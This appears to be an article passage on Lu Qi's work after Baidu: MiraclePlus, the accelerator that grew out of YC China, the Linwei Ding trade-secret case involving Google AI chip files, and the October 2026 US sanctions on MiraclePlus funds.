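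The business recovered while he ran it. Revenue rose 20 percent in 2017, to 84.8 billion yuan, and 31 percent year on year in the first quarter of 2018. The 2017 profit of 18.3 billion yuan included a one-off gain of about 4.2 billion yuan on Waimai. Advertising was still paying for the AI projects. In the quarterly results from Baidu (2018), Li credited search and the news feed with "strong monetization" but spoke of Apollo's "great potential".

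Fortune (2019) reported that Baidu's market value fell from a peak of $99 billion in May 2018 to $33 billion in August 2019. Over the same period, China's economy slowed and Baidu posted its first quarterly loss since it went public in 2005, so Lu's absence can't account for the whole decline.

### Apollo and DuerOS after Lu

Li Zhenyu took over the driving group and Jing Kun took over the Smart Living Group. Carmakers were less keen on Apollo than its long list of partners had suggested. Baidu later merged the level 3 and level 4 teams that Lu had kept apart and shifted its focus to running its own robotaxis, according to KrASIA. By November 2023 BYD, a large Chinese carmaker, had dropped one of Baidu's driving systems to develop its own, TMTPost (2023) reported. Baidu still uses the Apollo name for its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, and still uses DuerOS in its Xiaodu smart speakers.

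## Y Combinator China and MiraclePlus, 2018 to 2026

In August 2018, a month after giving up his executive post at Baidu, Lu took charge of YC China, a new branch of Y Combinator. Sam Altman, then Y Combinator's president, had recruited him to build a local version of its startup programme. Y Combinator closed the branch 15 months later, but Lu and his team carried on as an independent firm, MiraclePlus.

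### How an accelerator works

Startups often join an accelerator when they have little more than their founders and a prototype. The accelerator coaches them for a few months and introduces them to possible customers and partners. The programme ends with a demo day, when the founders present their companies to investors.

MiraclePlus kept Y Combinator's practice of offering every startup it admits the same terms, whereas a conventional venture capital fund picks a few companies and negotiates a price with each. It runs a three-month programme twice a year and, according to The Wire China, invests $300,000 in each startup for 7 percent of the equity. These terms value each startup at about $4.3 million including the investment, or about $4 million before it.

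The accelerator pays too much for its stake in most startups and far too little for its stake in the best ones. Suppose it invests $300,000 in each of 100 startups for 7 percent of each company. If 99 fail and the last is sold for $1 billion, the accelerator would receive $40 million on its $30 million investment, even if new shares sold to later investors had reduced its stake to 4 percent. Rejecting that one company would cost it far more than accepting another failure, so it has good reason to decide quickly and take chances on founders.

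### YC China and the split

More than 1,700 startups applied for YC China's first group, and Lu's team chose 22, or about one in 77.

On 21 November 2019 Y Combinator announced that it would close the branch. It said that, after a change in its leadership, it wanted to return to supporting startups through its Silicon Valley programme, which Chinese companies could still join. It also thought it was the wrong time for a version of the accelerator devoted to one country. The dispute between the United States and China over trade and technology was worsening, but Y Combinator described the closure as a strategic choice unrelated to the dispute.

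According to Lu, Y Combinator's leaders first proposed withdrawing from China in May 2019. The timing supports the official explanation, because Geoff Ralston became president that month after Altman left to concentrate on OpenAI. But it fits a political motive equally well, because the American government also put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on a trade blacklist that month. Lu said that global conditions called for a fully local organisation. He thought the Silicon Valley programme was no substitute, because it required startups to spend time in the United States, which was impractical for most Chinese founders.

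MiraclePlus started with its own money and staff. According to a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, its first fund had raised $55 million by the end of October 2019, before the split became public. That was enough for about 180 investments of $300,000 each, before running costs. The early backers included the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the University of Michigan and Liu Qiangdong, the founder of the online retailer JD.com.

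Founders kept applying after the firm lost the Y Combinator name. Lu said that the first group recruited as MiraclePlus, in spring 2020, drew 20 percent more applicants than the previous one. He asked applicants to explain in their pitches why the time was right for their idea. Thirty startups presented at the firm's first demo day under its new name, in November 2020, and most worked on technology such as chips, sensors, satellites, energy or life sciences.

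By October 2026 MiraclePlus had invested in more than 500 startups, according to *VC机构奇绩被美国制裁* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The startups include SiliconFlow, which runs trained AI models for other companies, and the robot maker AgiBot.

### Lu on large models

In the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Lu gave talks to Chinese founders about large models, as large neural networks trained on broad data are usually called in China. His main argument was that technology changes a whole industry when an important cost shifts from marginal, paid every time, to fixed, paid once for everyone. The web did this for information. A traveller once had to buy a map of each new city, but now an online map company pays to survey the streets and millions of people use the map at almost no extra cost.

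Lu thought large models would do the same for expertise. A client pays a lawyer again for every new question, while a company that has trained a model can offer the model's knowledge to any number of people. He expected physical action to come next, through robots and driverless cars. He advised founders to study the technology and work out what they wanted to build before acting, rather than chase the fashion for AI.

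The argument fits models less well than maps, because a model has to do a new calculation for every answer. Those calculations cost money, which is why SiliconFlow exists. The sources consulted contain little from Lu on AI risk, safety or regulation.

### Linwei Ding's application

The startup that got MiraclePlus into trouble with the American government joined its programme in August 2023. Its founder, Linwei Ding, was a software engineer at Google in California who worked on software for data centres that train AI models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleged that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He first copied the material into the Notes app on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The files described Google's AI chips and the software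 that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer.

In April 2023 Ding and the chairman of Rongshu, another Chinese startup, tried to raise money for a similar system. The Wire China, which covered the trial, reports that they met IDG Capital, Sequoia's Chinese arm and Sinovation Ventures, and that none invested. Sinovation wanted a fuller explanation of how the system would work. Ding left Rongshu later that month, and on 30 May he applied to MiraclePlus with his own company, Zhisuan.

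Prosecutors argued that Ding deceived MiraclePlus as well as Google. When MiraclePlus asked for a video of his product, he sent one in which, they alleged, he explained Google's technology. As one of his two required professional references, he named a Google vice president he had never met and gave an email address that prosecutors said he had created himself. When a MiraclePlus intern wrote to that address to arrange a conversation, whoever replied asked for a phone call instead of a video call. The next day Ding downloaded a program for disguising his voice. It is unclear whether the call took place.

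MiraclePlus had therefore made some checks, but had an obvious reason to ask more questions. At its demo day in Beijing on 24 November, one of Ding's slides described Google's computing platform and proposed to "replicate and upgrade it" for Chinese conditions. The next day, MiraclePlus published a summary that advertised his work on the platform. Ding still worked at Google and had not told Google about Zhisuan.

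Lu knew about the startup. In early November, Ding wrote to him that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, was offering to invest 10 million yuan if Lu took part in some form. If Ding reported the offer accurately, Lu's involvement could help a young company raise money. The offer is not evidence that Lu knew about the stolen files.

Google learned of the presentation around 29 December and locked Ding's laptop. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

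### The criminal case

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Both sets of charges concerned the same material, but the espionage charges also required prosecutors to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to acquit Ding or give him a new trial, but put off deciding whether prosecutors had proved that point (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). On 20 August he ruled that they had not and dismissed the espionage counts, but upheld the theft convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's pitches to state-controlled companies and his application to a Shanghai government talent programme.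 Chhabria thought this showed only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

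### The sanctions of October 2026

On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, or OFAC, added them to its sanctions list the same day:

- Qiji Chuangtan (Beijing) Investment Management, the company that manages MiraclePlus's funds;
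- MiraclePlus's first yuan fund, set up in June 2020;
- its second yuan fund, set up in October 2022;
- Beijing Qiji Chuangtan Zhiyuan Enterprise Management Center, a partnership that belongs to the first fund, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026);
- Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, Ding's startup.

All five are companies or partnerships. Lu is not on the list himself, and Ding was the only defendant in the criminal case.

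The law's Senate sponsors had China mainly in mind, but the government first used it against Russian targets, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Those sanctions also covered an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, which King & Spalding took as a sign that the law could reach companies with no direct part in a theft. Huxiu describes the October action as the second use of the law and the first against Chinese entities or an investor.

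OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) sets out the same five restrictions for the MiraclePlus funds and partnership:

- The United States freezes any property they have under its jurisdiction and bans all transactions with them, except imports of goods.
- American financial institutions may not lend them more than $10 million in any 12 months, with some exceptions.
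- Foreign exchange transactions that involve them and fall under American jurisdiction are illegal.
- So are bank transfers and payments that involve them and fall under American jurisdiction.
- Americans may not buy significant amounts of their shares or debt.

Huxiu emphasises that OFAC put the entities on its "menu-based" list, for which the government chooses particular measures, and not on its main list of blocked parties. But the measures chosen include the freeze and the ban on transactions, which already rule out almost any dealings with Americans. The ban on payments can also affect business between two Chinese companies, because dollar payments often pass through an American bank.

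OFAC also issued a temporary licence for ending dealings with MiraclePlus. It permits the transactions ordinarily needed to do so until 12:01 a.m. Eastern Time on 19 January 2027 but does not cover Zhisuan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

### Whether MiraclePlus invested

The State Department said that MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed capital for an ownership stake, and treated this as significant support for the theft. In a 20 October statement reported by TMTPost, MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan. It complained that OFAC had listed it without contacting it first, and said it was talking to the parties concerned to have the sanctions lifted as soon as possible.

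There was certainly an agreement to invest. Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that on about 20 November 2023 Ding signed over 7 percent of Zhisuan to a company affiliated with MiraclePlus "in exchange for investment capital". Huxiu's commentary reproduces, from the court file, parts of an agreement with the same date and percentage. It names MiraclePlus's second yuan fund as the investor and gives the price as 5.026 million yuan.

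That was about $700,000 at the time, which valued Zhisuan at roughly $10 million, more than twice the valuation implied by the $300,000 that The Wire China describes as standard. MiraclePlus may have raised its offer by then, or its yuan funds may have used different terms.

The deal may well have collapsed before MiraclePlus paid any money. Google discovered Ding's presentation less than six weeks after he signed the agreement, and the indictment mentions the agreement but does not allege that MiraclePlus paid. A company normally updates the official register when it gains a shareholder, but Huxiu found that the register lists Ding as Zhisuan's only shareholder and records no change since the company was formed on 17 October 2023.

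This is the most likely explanation, and it would reconcile the agreement with MiraclePlus's denial. But the register can't prove it, because a company may fail to record a new shareholder. The State Department may also have unpublished evidence of a payment. Bank records would show whether a payment was made.

### Whether an investment would count as support

Even if MiraclePlus paid, Huxiu's commentator doubts that the money supported a theft. Ding began taking files in May 2022, 18 months before the agreement, and the law covers support for stealing trade secrets, which is different from investing in a company that a thief later founds. However, according to evidence at Ding's trial, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer in December 2023, after he had signed the agreement and presented at the demo day, which weakens the argument about timing. The government could also argue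 that funding Zhisuan would have helped him profit from what he had taken. Neither point shows that MiraclePlus helped him obtain the files.

The government could have sanctioned MiraclePlus even if Ding had completely deceived it. Under the law, people who steal or benefit from trade secrets must have known about the theft or had reason to know, but this requirement does not apply to people who provide significant support. MiraclePlus also had no chance to defend itself at Ding's trial, since it was not a party to the case.

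Huxiu warns that this puts other accelerators at risk, because they all fund startups, coach them and put them on a stage. The risk is greatest for firms that back engineers from large American companies, whose experience there often attracts investors.

### What the sanctions change

The restrictions apply to MiraclePlus's yuan funds, whose assets are probably mostly in China. Its dollar funds are not on the list, but they may still be affected because OFAC listed the management company. American investors in a dollar fund would need to find out whether that company has any role in running it. Huxiu concludes that the dollar funds are unaffected, but it expects some investors, banks and business partners to keep their distance as a precaution.

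Startups that took MiraclePlus's money are in a better position. OFAC generally extends a freeze to companies in which blocked parties own at least half the shares, and MiraclePlus usually buys only 7 percent. An American fund could therefore buy new shares from one of these startups, but not the shares that a blocked MiraclePlus fund already holds. An American company buying the whole startup would need a licence or some other lawful way to deal with MiraclePlus's stake, which may deter some buyers.

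China's commerce ministry condemned the sanctions on 20 October and promised "necessary measures" without specifying them. Chinese law forbids organisations to carry out discriminatory foreign restrictions against Chinese companies. A business that operates in both countries could face American penalties for dealing with MiraclePlus and legal trouble in China for refusing to.

Lu also sits on SAP's supervisory board, which oversees the company's executives. The October designations do not name him, so they do not bar him from that seat. But SAP has a large American business, so it has good reason to keep his board work separate from any dealings with MiraclePlus.
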